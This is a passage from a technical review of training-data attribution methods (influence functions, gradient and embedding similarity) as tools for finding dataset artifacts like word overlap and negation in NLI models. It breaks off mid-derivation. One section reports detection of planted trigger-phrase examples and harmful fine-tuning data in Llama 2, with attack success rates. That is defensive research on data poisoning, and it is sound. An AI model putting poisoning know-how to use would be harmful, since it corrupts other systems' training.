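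The test also provides little evidence about single examples, because a group of 1,000 can have the predicted effect even if the order within it is mostly wrong. Part of the drop may also come from a change in the mix of labels. In a HANS case that Han and colleagues print, the four most supportive training pairs are all labeled "entailment" and the two most opposing ones are labeled "non-entailment". If that is typical, removing the top 1,000 removes perhaps 30% of the entailment pairs in the training set, and a model that has seen fewer of these pairs will probably predict entailment less confidently, whichever ones are missing. Removing a random sample with the same mix of labels would have been a stricter comparison.

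### Similarity search on the same test

Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed fewer examples and compared more methods. For each of 50 probes per dataset, they removed the top 50 or top 500 training examples from a training set of 6,920 sentences for SST-2 or 10,000 pairs for MNLI. They computed the gradient scores using only the last layer. The table shows the average change in the probability of the original prediction, again in percentage points.

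| Score | SST-2, top 50 | SST-2, top 500 | MNLI, top 50 | MNLI, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −2.8 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −2.9 |
| Influence function | −5.4 | −52.6 | −4.2 | −40.7 |
| Gradient dot product | −5.8 | −51.6 | −2.2 | −44.6 |
| RelatIF | −7.1 | −53.7 | −6.8 | −34.7 |
| Gradient cosine | −8.2 | −52.8 | −3.0 | −27.9 |
| Representer points | −11.4 | −49.0 | −0.2 | −23.0 |
| Embedding distance | −2.8 | −54.0 | −10.2 | −26.6 |
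| Embedding cosine | −7.2 | −43.0 | −8.8 | −30.6 |
| Embedding dot product | −5.9 | −51.3 | −10.6 | −27.3 |

Results for random removal varied by about 2 points, so many of the small differences between methods are no larger than chance variation. With 50 MNLI examples removed, all three similarity searches did better than random removal, but influence functions did not. With 500 removed, influence functions and the gradient dot product beat every similarity search by at least 10 points. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that similarity search is surprisingly competitive, which is fair for sentiment but overstates how well it did with 500 MNLI examples removed.

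The sentiment drops are also about nine times as large as the one Han and colleagues found, even though 500 sentences are a smaller share of the data. The two studies used different training sets and scored different layers, which may explain the difference. The size of a drop is not comparable between studies.

The two scores that do best in the last column are not normalized, so both tend to rank the same large-gradient examples highly regardless of the probe. Removing 500 such examples may disturb the model's predictions in general, which the removal test would count as success. Yet the examples these scores rank highest have barely more lexical overlap than a random sample. A ranking can therefore pass the removal test and still be nearly useless for finding an artifact.

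### Different rankings, similar results

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each method to rank 500 training examples for each of 100 probes, then compared the rankings using Spearman correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The gradient methods agreed closely with each other, whether or not they used the Hessian, but correlated only modestly with similarity search.

Two methods can disagree about which examples matter and still do equally well when those examples are removed, probably because the training data is redundant. If thousands of training pairs teach a model that overlap means entailment, removing any one of many different sets of 500 would weaken that association. A method that passes the removal test has found one of these sets, but the examples outside it may matter just as much.

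The disagreement looks sharper in newer models. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five tasks. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The correlation between plain gradient scores and Hessian-adjusted ones was also negligible, unlike in BERT.

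They also tried a more lenient measure. For each probe, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents and fitted a small regression to predict, from one method's scores, which document in a pair another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Methods of the same kind often exceeded 75%, but gradients and embeddings never predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that pairwise agreement may explain why different methods perform alike in applications, but this is hard to believe for gradients and embeddings given how poorly they predict each other. The measure can also overstate agreement, because the regression can use a negative weight, so a method that ranks everything in reverse counts as a good predictor.

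### Rankings from an untrained model

A ranking of training examples should depend on what the model has learned. The randomized-model test, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues took from earlier work, checks this by ranking the examples with the trained model and again with a copy whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are similar, they depend mostly on the texts or the architecture.

On MNLI, all the methods passed, with correlations between −0.002 and 0.053. On sentiment, influence functions (−0.30), gradient dot products (−0.29) and representer points (−0.22) failed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the negative values curious and don't explain them. RelatIF and gradient cosine both had correlations of −0.02 on sentiment, which is another reason to normalize.

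Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a randomly ordered list would also pass. The embedding dot product did best, and it almost never ranked a training example as the top influence on itself.

### The fragility dispute

Influence functions assume that the loss is convex and that the model has been trained to the minimum, and a BERT classifier usually violates both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured how much this matters, using images and flower measurements. It compared influence scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining, which deletes one example, continues training from the existing parameters, and records how the probe's loss changes.

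In a small network for the flower data, the rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of removing examples and retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Some large networks did better on the CIFAR-10 photos, with correlations near 0.6 or above. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photos, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images examined.

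Some of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining comes from the retraining itself. Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more rounds with no examples deleted, and one test image's loss changed by 0.679. Changes that large would hide any effect of removing a single photo, so they suggest measuring the effect of removing groups instead. In their small digit network with weight decay, scores matched retraining well for the 100 highest-ranked examples and much worse for examples further down. This is mildly encouraging for artifact detection, which relies on the top of the ranking.

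The main reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They split the mismatch between scores and retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a small step away from the existing parameters.
- **Proximity.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from those parameters.
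- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished learning, which has nothing to do with the deleted example.
- **Linearization.** The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse-Hessian product.

Across their neural networks, including a small language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues argue that these are not errors, because the formula answers a different question. They call the quantity it does estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For deleting example z from a model with parameters θ̂, it is the θ that minimizes

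$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

D_i measures how far the output on training example i has moved from the trained model's output. At θ̂, the first and last terms and their gradients are zero, so only the middle term moves the parameters, in the direction that makes the model worse on z. The other two terms keep its other predictions and its parameters close to those of the trained model.

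Bae and colleagues then compared influence scores with the results of deleting one random example at a time from a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlations for five networks.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
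| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so individual values are rough, but the contrast is clear. One could object that a good match shows only that the arithmetic works, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF to match the formula. They answer that the PBRF serves many of the same purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples.

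For diagnosing an artifact, the PBRF may be a better measure than the effect of retraining. As with near copies, deleting one SNLI contradiction that contains "nobody" and retraining would change almost nothing, even if the cue determines the prediction. A researcher diagnosing an artifact wants to know which examples the present model's prediction depends on, and the PBRF, as a local measure, comes closer to showing that. It is a poor guide to repairing a dataset, however, because repair depends on what a newly trained model would do.

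Bae and colleagues also found that linearization error rises sharply as more examples are removed. Testing groups of examples, as Basu and colleagues recommend, makes the effect easier to measure, but the influence formula was derived for small changes, and removing a group is a larger one. The scores can still predict the direction of the effect, at least for the most supportive examples, as Han and colleagues found when they removed a tenth of the data.

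### Language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to models with 52 billion parameters and found their estimates competitive with iterative estimates that take much more compute. This comparison tests how accurately the scores are calculated, but not whether removing the top-ranked examples would affect the model most.

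In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that the answer is no. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the same class as the probe. When harmful examples made up 8% of Llama 2's fine-tuning data, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first for at most 7.3% of harmful probes. Ranking by similarity between the model's internal representations did so for 97.7%. On a dataset of emotions, the gradient methods scored 27% to 33% and similarity scored 88.5%. The gradient methods did much better on arithmetic problems (94% to 99%) and when harmful examples made up half of the data (82.5% to 95%). They also did fairly well at finding planted examples with the same trigger phrase as the probe when the data contained only one such phrase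 (72% to 82%).

These results are weaker evidence against influence scores than they seem. Nobody retrained a model to check that examples of the same class were the influential ones, and a similarity search is naturally good at finding examples of the same class. Li, Zhao and colleagues did fine-tune models on the examples each method selected, and the similarity selections worked better on two of the three datasets. But that shows which examples make good training data, which isn't quite the same as showing which ones produced a given prediction. Their influence formulas also lack normalization, so a few large gradients may have dominated the rankings.

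They give three reasons for the failures. One is damping, which reduces the influence score to little more than a gradient dot product when the Hessian has few directions with any curvature. Another is that fine-tuning may not converge. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not match changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful or on benign data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, yet attacks succeeded 91% of the time on the model trained on harmful data and 0.5% of the time on the other. This third argument is the weakest, because an influence score also depends on the direction of the movement, through its product with the probe's gradient, and two movements of equal length can have opposite effects.

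Later benchmarks give mixed results. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, simple baselines were sometimes preferable, and the results depended on the evaluation setup. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark with a known ground truth and reports that attribution gets consistently worse when the data contain repetition and distractors. Artifacts are repetitive almost by definition, so attribution probably works less well on them.

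In *Under the Influence*, the study closest to artifact detection, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose a property of text, such as a grammatical construction. They trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so that the removed sentences had demonstrably made a difference. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

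To isolate the property, they ranked sentences by the difference between each sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and its influence on a minimally different wrong one. The table gives the best result of three influence methods on their largest corpus, which has 5.6 billion tokens. For the facts, it gives two results, the higher from that corpus and the lower from Wikipedia.

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten |
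|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Questions with "which" and similar words | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% and 26% |

Many of the remaining sentences were related to the property but didn't have it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn the agreement between "boy" and the pronoun. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, found the reflexives 100% of the time and matched the best influence method on the questions, but did worse on the others. Sindlinger and colleagues used one architecture and a single training run per corpus, so their results can't show how much these shares would vary.

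For reflexives and words that need a negation, the ranking reliably brought up the relevant properties only when it contrasted a right sentence with a wrong one. For the other constructions and the facts, using only the correct sentence produced a similar ranking.

### How accurate a ranking has to be

Finding an artifact takes less accuracy than identifying the one example responsible for a prediction. Suppose a pattern occurs in 20% of the training data and in 60% of the examples that truly support a prediction, and that half of a method's top 100 examples are mistakes, drawn at random from the training data. The pattern will then occur in about 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of the list. The expected rate in 100 randomly chosen examples is 20%, with a standard error of 4 points, so the pattern is five standard errors above chance even though half the list is wrong. Averaging over many probes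 makes the excess clearer.

This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues found an exception in the factual test on Wikipedia, where 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalization, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. In SNLI, short hypotheses are more often entailments. A researcher who used such a score there could find short hypotheses at the top of the ranking and conclude that the model relies on length. The preference would have come from the score, and using more probes would make the false result look more certain.

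Similarity search has a related problem. If every probe contains "nobody", it will tend to return training examples that contain "nobody", whether or not the word affected the prediction.

One precaution that takes little compute is to repeat the ranking with an untrained copy of the model. If the pattern is just as common at the top of that list, its frequency there comes from the texts or the scoring method, and the trained model's ranking is not evidence that the model learned the pattern.

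## Measuring a suspected artifact from the pattern of influence scores

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to show how a model treats a group of overlapping pairs, but the results don't show how much overlap mattered for any single pair. Han and colleagues proposed a measure for individual predictions. They reasoned that if a model relied on an artifact for a prediction, the training examples that most influenced that prediction should contain the artifact unusually often.

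One of Han and colleagues' probes has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly answers "entailment". One of the training examples that most strongly support this answer is a pair of identical sentences, "Because you're having fun". One of those that most strongly oppose it is a pair labeled "non-entailment", in which the premise describes initiatives to raise awareness of personal finance and the hypothesis rearranges the same words to claim that personal finance is an initiative. Neither pair is about managers or secretaries, but in both the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. Han and colleagues suspect that the model was matching words and had not learned how the passive relates to the active.

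### Turning the scores into one number

For a single probe, the measure takes five steps:

1. Compute the influence score of every training example on the prediction.
2. Standardize the scores, so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
3. Compute the suspected feature for every training example. For lexical overlap, this is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a quadratic curve that predicts the feature o from the standardized score s:

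$$o=a+bs+cs^2$$

5. Read off the quadratic coefficient, c.

If c is positive, the curve bends upwards at both ends, so overlap is higher among examples with extreme scores of either sign. Han and colleagues expect c to be zero for an irrelevant feature.

The artifact should appear at both ends for the same reason that A and C did in the earlier worked example. If the model predicts "entailment" for a probe with high overlap, training pairs that also have high overlap support the prediction when they are labeled "entailment" and oppose it when they are labeled "non-entailment".

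A straight line would miss such a pattern. Suppose training examples with scores of −5, 0 and 5 have overlaps of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. The best-fitting straight line is flat, as if scores and overlaps were unrelated, but the quadratic passes through all three points with c = 0.008.

The training examples that most strongly oppose a prediction also help check whether labels alone explain high word overlap. Entailed hypotheses share more words with their premises than other hypotheses do, and the strongest supporters of an "entailment" prediction tend to have that label, so high overlap among them could come from the label alone. The label can't explain high overlap among opponents labeled "non-entailment".

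Han and colleagues do not state which variable their curve predicts, but their coefficients for HANS probes, about 0.003, make sense only if it predicts overlap from the score. If it predicted the score from overlap instead, its quadratic term could change the score by at most 0.003 standard deviations, which is far too little to notice. High-overlap supporters and opponents would also cancel each other out.

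### How large the effect is

The coefficient looks tiny because it multiplies the square of the score. The table shows how many percentage points the quadratic term adds to the expected overlap, given the average coefficients that Han and colleagues report for HANS probes and for ordinary MNLI probes. It leaves out the linear term, which they do not report.

| Standardized score | c = 0.00328 (HANS) | c = 0.00065 (MNLI) |
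|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ±2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| ±5 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| ±10 | 32.8 | 6.5 |

*Influence function analysis*, the code that Han and colleagues released, includes a ranking for the premise "The athlete by the doctors encouraged the senator" and the hypothesis "The athlete encouraged the senator". The scores run from −15.8 to +10.7, although scores of 10 would practically never occur in a normal distribution. For this probe, c is 0.00374.

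Exact word matches in that ranking support the idea that the artifact appears at both ends. On average, 73% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise for the ten strongest supporters, and 69% for the ten strongest opponents. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report 40% for random MNLI pairs.

The curve itself fits less well. Without its linear term, and with an average overlap of 0.40, it predicts an overlap of 0.67 for those ten supporters, which is fairly close to the count. For the ten opponents it predicts 1.13, which is impossible because overlap can't exceed 1. A linear term could correct part of the error, but the real relation has to level off while the quadratic keeps rising.

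The coefficient also depends heavily on a few dozen examples, because an example's effect on the curvature grows roughly with the square of its score. The squared standardized scores add up to 10,000, the number of training examples. The 20 strongest supporters and 20 strongest opponents of the athlete prediction contribute about 4,400 of that total, so 0.4% of the training set accounts for about 44% of the variance in the scores.

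Some of these examples look mislabeled. One pairs "Sorry, Tuppence" with itself but is labeled "non-entailment". In another, a sentence about press coverage of Bill Clinton is labeled as entailing that some shoreline homes have hot tubs. A few such errors can noticeably change c in either direction, so it is worth recomputing c without the most extreme examples.

### Results for HANS and ordinary pairs

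Han and colleagues used the partly frozen BERT from the removal test, for which they had merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". The model reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI. They probed it with 30 HANS pairs, one for each sentence pattern in HANS, and 50 ordinary MNLI pairs.

| Probes | Average c for overlap (× 0.001) |
|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts entailment | 3.28 |
| HANS, model predicts non-entailment | 3.30 |
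| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the overlap when it predicts "non-entailment", and that it relies less on overlap for ordinary pairs than for HANS pairs.

The near-equality of 3.28 and 3.30 also illustrates that c can't be used to determine which answer the artifact favored. With two labels, switching the label under study reverses the sign of every standardized score. This doesn't change c, which multiplies the square of the score, so c would be the same if the model had given the other answer.

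The coefficient doesn't show whether the artifact decided the answer, either. One HANS probe has the premise "Since the author introduced the actors, the senators called the tourists" and the hypothesis "The senators called the tourists". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the model wrongly answered "non-entailment". If overlap pushes this model towards "entailment", something else must have outweighed it. Yet c is 0.00359, almost as high as for the athlete pair, where the model answered "entailment".

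One can recover the direction by keeping the signs of the scores and comparing the average score of high-overlap examples with that of low-overlap ones. A positive difference means that, on balance, the high-overlap examples support the prediction. Han and Tsvetkov later developed a related comparison between matched groups of training examples, called the confound influence difference.

The lower coefficient for ordinary pairs is hard to interpret because those pairs also have less overlap. In Han and colleagues' example, the premise is "And uh as a matter of fact he's a draft dodger" and the hypothesis is "They dodged the draft, I'll have you know". Only one of the hypothesis's eight words, "draft", occurs in the premise. A model that relied on overlap whenever it was present would have little to rely on here. Testing whether the model uses overlap less in natural text would require natural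 pairs with as much overlap as the HANS pairs.

That probe still has a coefficient of 0.00074, so some of the curvature may appear regardless of what the probe contains. This could be because training examples with large gradients have more overlap than average. If so, the coefficient for ordinary pairs is a better baseline than zero, and the HANS probes exceed it by about 2.6 in the table's units.

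### Overlap and negation in the same probe

Han and colleagues also gave the model pairs in which two cues favor different answers. They took the HANS pairs labeled "entailment" and negated the hypothesis, which makes "non-entailment" the right answer. For example, "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor". Overlap still favors "entailment" in these pairs, while negation favors "non-entailment". The released code lists 15 negated pairs.

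| Probes | c for overlap (× 0.001) | c for negation (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Original hypothesis | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| Negated hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

When the hypothesis contains a negation, the overlap coefficient falls sharply and the negation coefficient becomes positive. Han and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes both artifacts and that the two compete.

The coefficient for the 15 probes may have fallen simply because negation reduced their overlap, without any competition between cues. Negating "saw" adds "did" and "not" and changes the verb to "see", and none of these words occurs in the premise. Counting exact words, the probes' average overlap falls from 100% to 54%. Their coefficient drops to 0.53, close to the 0.65 for ordinary pairs.

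A better test would add the negation without reducing the overlap. The premise could be "The lawyers who did not see the bankers saw the professor", with the hypothesis "The lawyers did not see the professor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and the right answer is still "non-entailment". If the overlap coefficient fell for such pairs, the case for competition would be much stronger.

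The change in the negation coefficient is also small. If negation is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a quadratic coefficient of 0.00027 raises its expected frequency by only 0.7 percentage points at five standard deviations, while the original value of −0.00113 lowers it by 2.8 points. Even that decrease may be a side effect of overlap, because a "not" that occurs only in the hypothesis reduces overlap by definition. If high-overlap pairs are concentrated at both ends of the ranking, pairs with such negations should be rarer there, whether or not the model uses negation.

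Han and colleagues report no margins of error for the coefficients, but their averages give a rough idea of the variation. The value of 3.05 is below both HANS averages in the earlier table, presumably because it covers only the 15 entailment pairs. The other 15 HANS pairs would then have to average about 3.5. If two halves of the same set of probes can differ by 0.5, a value of 0.27 can't be relied on without an estimate of its uncertainty.

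### Overlap among the top-ranked examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the same idea without fitting a curve. They drew 1,000 HANS pairs, kept the ones their model wrongly labeled "entailment", and measured the average overlap of the training examples that each method ranked highest.

| Score | Top example | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 0.43 | 0.44 |
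| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Representer points | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| RelatIF | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Embedding distance | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Embedding dot product | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Sentence-BERT similarity | 0.38–0.39 | 0.39–0.41 |

Plain influence functions barely improve on random choice, while normalized influence and two of the similarity searches retrieve examples with clearly more lexical overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that gradient methods without normalization can't usefully identify this overlap, but Han and colleagues found a clear pattern with such a method. The standardization Han and colleagues applied makes no difference here, because subtracting one number from all the scores for a probe and dividing by another doesn't change their ranking.

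The studies differ in several ways:

| | Han and colleagues | Pezeshkpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the score | last four and output layer | output layer only |
| Training examples compared | all 10,000, both ends | top 1 or top 10 |
| HANS probes | 30, whatever the prediction | those wrongly labeled "entailment" |
| Reported MNLI accuracy | 84.6% | 71.2% |

The choice of probes probably does not explain the disagreement, because if overlap misleads the model anywhere, it should do so on the pairs that Pezeshkpour and colleagues selected. Looking only at the supportive end doesn't fully explain it either, because the ten strongest supporters of the athlete prediction have an average overlap of 73%. However, that is only one probe, and its coefficient is above the average.

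The choice of layers is a more plausible cause, because gradients from deeper layers contain more detail about how the model processed the sentence pair. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues got similar rankings from five layers and from the output layer alone, which counts against this explanation. Differences between the two trained models, or in how each study approximated the Hessian, may also have contributed.

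The rankings in Han and colleagues also repeat examples. All six examples printed for the secretary and manager probe also appear near the top or bottom of the ranking for the athlete probe. They may recur because both probes have full overlap, or because the examples have large gradients. Large gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the same extreme examples would then produce about the same coefficient for ordinary probes, and that coefficient is only a fifth as high. Calculating both measures from a single set of scores would show how far the two studies disagree.

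The 0.56 for normalized influence is less impressive than it seems, because random choice is too easy a baseline. When a model predicts "entailment", the training examples with the highest gradient cosine will nearly all be labeled "entailment", and those pairs already have more overlap. Embedding searches probably have the same problem even though they ignore the labels, because a trained classifier tends to place examples with the same label close together. Random examples labeled "entailment" would be a fairer baseline.

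The Sentence-BERT row helps to rule out another explanation, that general similarity between texts is enough to bring up overlapping pairs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose text encoder, without training it on their task, and its most similar examples had no more overlap than random ones. The higher values appear only with embeddings or gradients from the model trained on the task.

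### Is the pattern necessary or sufficient?

Han and colleagues write that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is a "necessary" but not a "sufficient" condition for concluding that the model used it. They are right that it is not sufficient, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is necessary.

It is not sufficient partly because different features can occur in the same examples. Suppose a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise, and otherwise ignores word overlap. Suppose such pairs make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the most influential examples. All of them have full overlap, as do 5% of the remaining pairs in each group. Full overlap then occurs in about 10% of the training data and about 53% of the most influential examples. A researcher who measured only overlap would find a strong effect and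 identify the wrong rule.

A training example can also have high influence because it resembles the probe in a way that the model ignores. To show this, we add a third feature, "topic", to the small logistic model from the worked example and give it a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the model's predictions. The probe has the cue and the topic but not the core feature, and the model predicts "positive". The table gives the gradient dot products for two training examples labeled "positive".

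| Example | (core, cue, topic) | Gradient | Dot product with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −0.269, −0.269) | – |
| Shares the cue | (1, 1, 0) | (−0.119, −0.119, 0) | 0.032 |
| Shares the topic | (1, 0, 1) | (−0.269, 0, −0.269) | 0.072 |

The example that shares only the topic, which the model does not use, ranks higher than the one that shares the cue. This score is correct, since further training on the topic example would raise the topic's weight and with it the probability of "positive". The score measures how the prediction would respond to a change in the training data, which can involve different features from those behind the current prediction.

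The results in Pezeshkpour and colleagues are one reason to doubt that the pattern is necessary. For the same model and the same mistaken predictions, they found overlap of 0.56 with RelatIF but 0.44 with plain influence functions. Whether the model relied on overlap can't depend on which formula someone applies afterwards. If the pattern were necessary, a researcher who used only plain influence functions would have to conclude that overlap played almost no part.

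The large-gradient examples that dominate a plain ranking can hide an artifact by pulling down the average overlap. Suppose three quarters of the top ten are such examples, with an average overlap of 0.40, and the rest have an average overlap of 0.56. The overall average is then 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.44, the value in the table.

An artifact can also be hard to detect when the model has learned it thoroughly. Once the model classifies high-overlap entailment pairs correctly and with confidence, their gradients are close to zero, so the examples it learned the artifact from get low scores. High-overlap pairs labeled "non-entailment" keep large gradients because the model gets them wrong. The artifact should then appear mainly among the opponents. The athlete probe is consistent with this, as its 20th-strongest opponent has a score of −10.5, compared with 5.9 for its 20th-strongest supporter.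 A measure based only on the most supportive examples, like the overlap rates above, could miss such an artifact.

The evidence from opponents is also limited, because removing them had much less effect in the retraining test than removing supporters. Mislabeled pairs also tend to collect among the opponents. So a high coefficient is a reason to investigate an artifact further, but a low one from plain influence scores is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

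### Controls that make the measure more informative

**Shuffled scores.** To test whether a coefficient could be due to chance, one can randomly shuffle the scores among the training examples and refit the curve, repeating this a thousand times. For the athlete probe, the shuffled coefficients should have a standard deviation of roughly 0.0003, assuming that overlap has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the training set. The real coefficient, 0.00374, is more than ten times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Small coefficients, such as 0.00027 for negation, need this test most. But shuffling can't rule out a systematic cause, because it also breaks any link between overlap and gradient size.

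Researchers can compare each highly influential example with a training example that has the same label, a similar length and a similar gradient size, but an influence score near zero for the probe. If overlap is just as high in the matched examples, the pattern comes from the kind of example that tends to have extreme scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use a random baseline that ignores labels, and matching would correct this.

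**Irrelevant features.** A feature that the model has no reason to use should have a coefficient near zero, and measuring a few such features tests this. For overlap, a useful one is the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise of a different, randomly chosen pair. Hypotheses made up of common words will score high on this feature too, even though the premise is unrelated. If the feature's coefficient is close to the one for real overlap, the overlap measure is detecting something about the hypotheses alone.

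A separate curve for each feature can't distinguish the effects of features that occur together. To address this, one can reverse the regression and predict the squared score from overlap, negation, length, label and gradient size together. The coefficient for overlap then shows whether high-overlap examples have more extreme scores than other examples with the same values for the other features. This would help show whether the negative coefficient for negation was a side effect of overlap. The regression can't separate features that nearly always occur together or account for features left out of it.

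HANS pairs rewritten to remove the word overlap make better controls than ordinary MNLI pairs, which also differ from HANS pairs in vocabulary, length and style. For the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", the hypothesis could be "The assistant motivated the boss", which means much the same but shares only the word "the" with the premise. If the coefficient stays near 0.003, the pattern doesn't depend on the probe's overlap and probably comes from the training examples or the scoring method. If it falls, the pattern does depend on overlap, which could mean that the model relies on overlap or only that the score favors training examples resembling the probe.

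## Comparing matched groups of examples and training the difference away

An influence ranking can make an artifact look important when only the label matters. Suppose a dataset has sentences labeled long or short, 90% of the long ones begin with "Positive.", and 90% of the short ones begin with "Negative." Suppose also that influence depends only on whether two sentences have the same label. For a long probe, the top of the ranking consists of long sentences, so 90% of them begin with "Positive.", compared with half of the whole dataset. Someone who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that the model uses the prefix.

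Han and Tsvetkov avoid this problem by comparing only training examples that have the probe's label. Group A contains those that share the probe's spurious attribute, such as its prefix, and group B contains those that don't. The confound influence difference (CID) is the gap between the mean influence of the two groups:

$$\mathrm{CID}(p)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{z\in A}\mathcal I(z,p)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\mathcal I(z,p)$$

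In the imaginary case above, every example in both groups has the same influence, so the CID is 0. If the model uses the prefix, the examples that share it should support the prediction more than those that don't, and the CID should be positive. Han and Tsvetkov measure influence with the cosine similarity between gradients, so examples with large gradients can't dominate either average. The CID also keeps the sign of the effect, which the quadratic coefficient loses.

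Matching on the label doesn't control for anything else. If contradictions containing "nobody" also tend to be short, a positive CID for "nobody" could come from length. A CID of zero isn't always the right baseline, either. In the small logistic model from earlier, "topic" has a weight of 0. For the probe with core 0, cue 1 and topic 1, a "positive" training example with all three features has a gradient cosine of 0.82, and one that lacks only the topic has 0.50. The CID for topic is therefore 0.32, although topic has no effect on the model's predictions.

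### A task with a planted cue

Han and Tsvetkov tested the CID on TextLen, a synthetic task in which BERT classifies sentences as long or short. They took 1,500 training sentences from the CoNLL-2003 dataset and trimmed half to about 15 tokens and half to about 25, with a standard deviation of 4 in each class. Then they put "Negative." in front of 90% of the short sentences and "Positive." in front of 90% of the long ones, and swapped the prefixes for the rest. In the test set, the prefix matches the label only 50% of the time.

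The two length distributions overlap, so splitting at 20 tokens would classify only about 89% of sentences correctly. The prefix alone classifies 90% of the training set correctly, so it is at least as useful as length during training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model classified every training sentence correctly, so its training accuracy did not show how it did so.

The influence scores were more informative. For a typical long probe with the prefix "Positive.", the mean influence of long training sentences with that prefix was 0.15 higher than that of long sentences with the other prefix. The table gives the average CID at the end of training for 40 probes.

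| Training | Final CID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.093 |
| Influence tuning | 0.035 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no prefixes in the data | 0.019 |

The model trained without prefixes gives a rough idea of how large a CID can be when there is no cue. It can't show how large the CID would be if the prefixes were present but the model didn't use them, as happened with the topic in the logistic example. A closer control would keep the prefixes in the training data but assign them at random.

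### Turning the difference into a loss

Influence tuning, the method in the middle row, trains the model to reduce the CID. For each probe, Han and Tsvetkov draw a few training examples from each group and use the squared difference between the two means as a loss:

$$J=\left(\bar{\mathcal I}_A-\bar{\mathcal I}_B\right)^2$$

Training alternates between the ordinary loss and the influence loss. On TextLen, training made five passes on the influence loss after every 50 ordinary steps. Each pass used 75 random probes and five examples per group. The model's architecture stays the same.

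Minimizing J requires the gradient of an influence score, which is itself made of gradients, so second derivatives come in. For a plain dot product of gradients,

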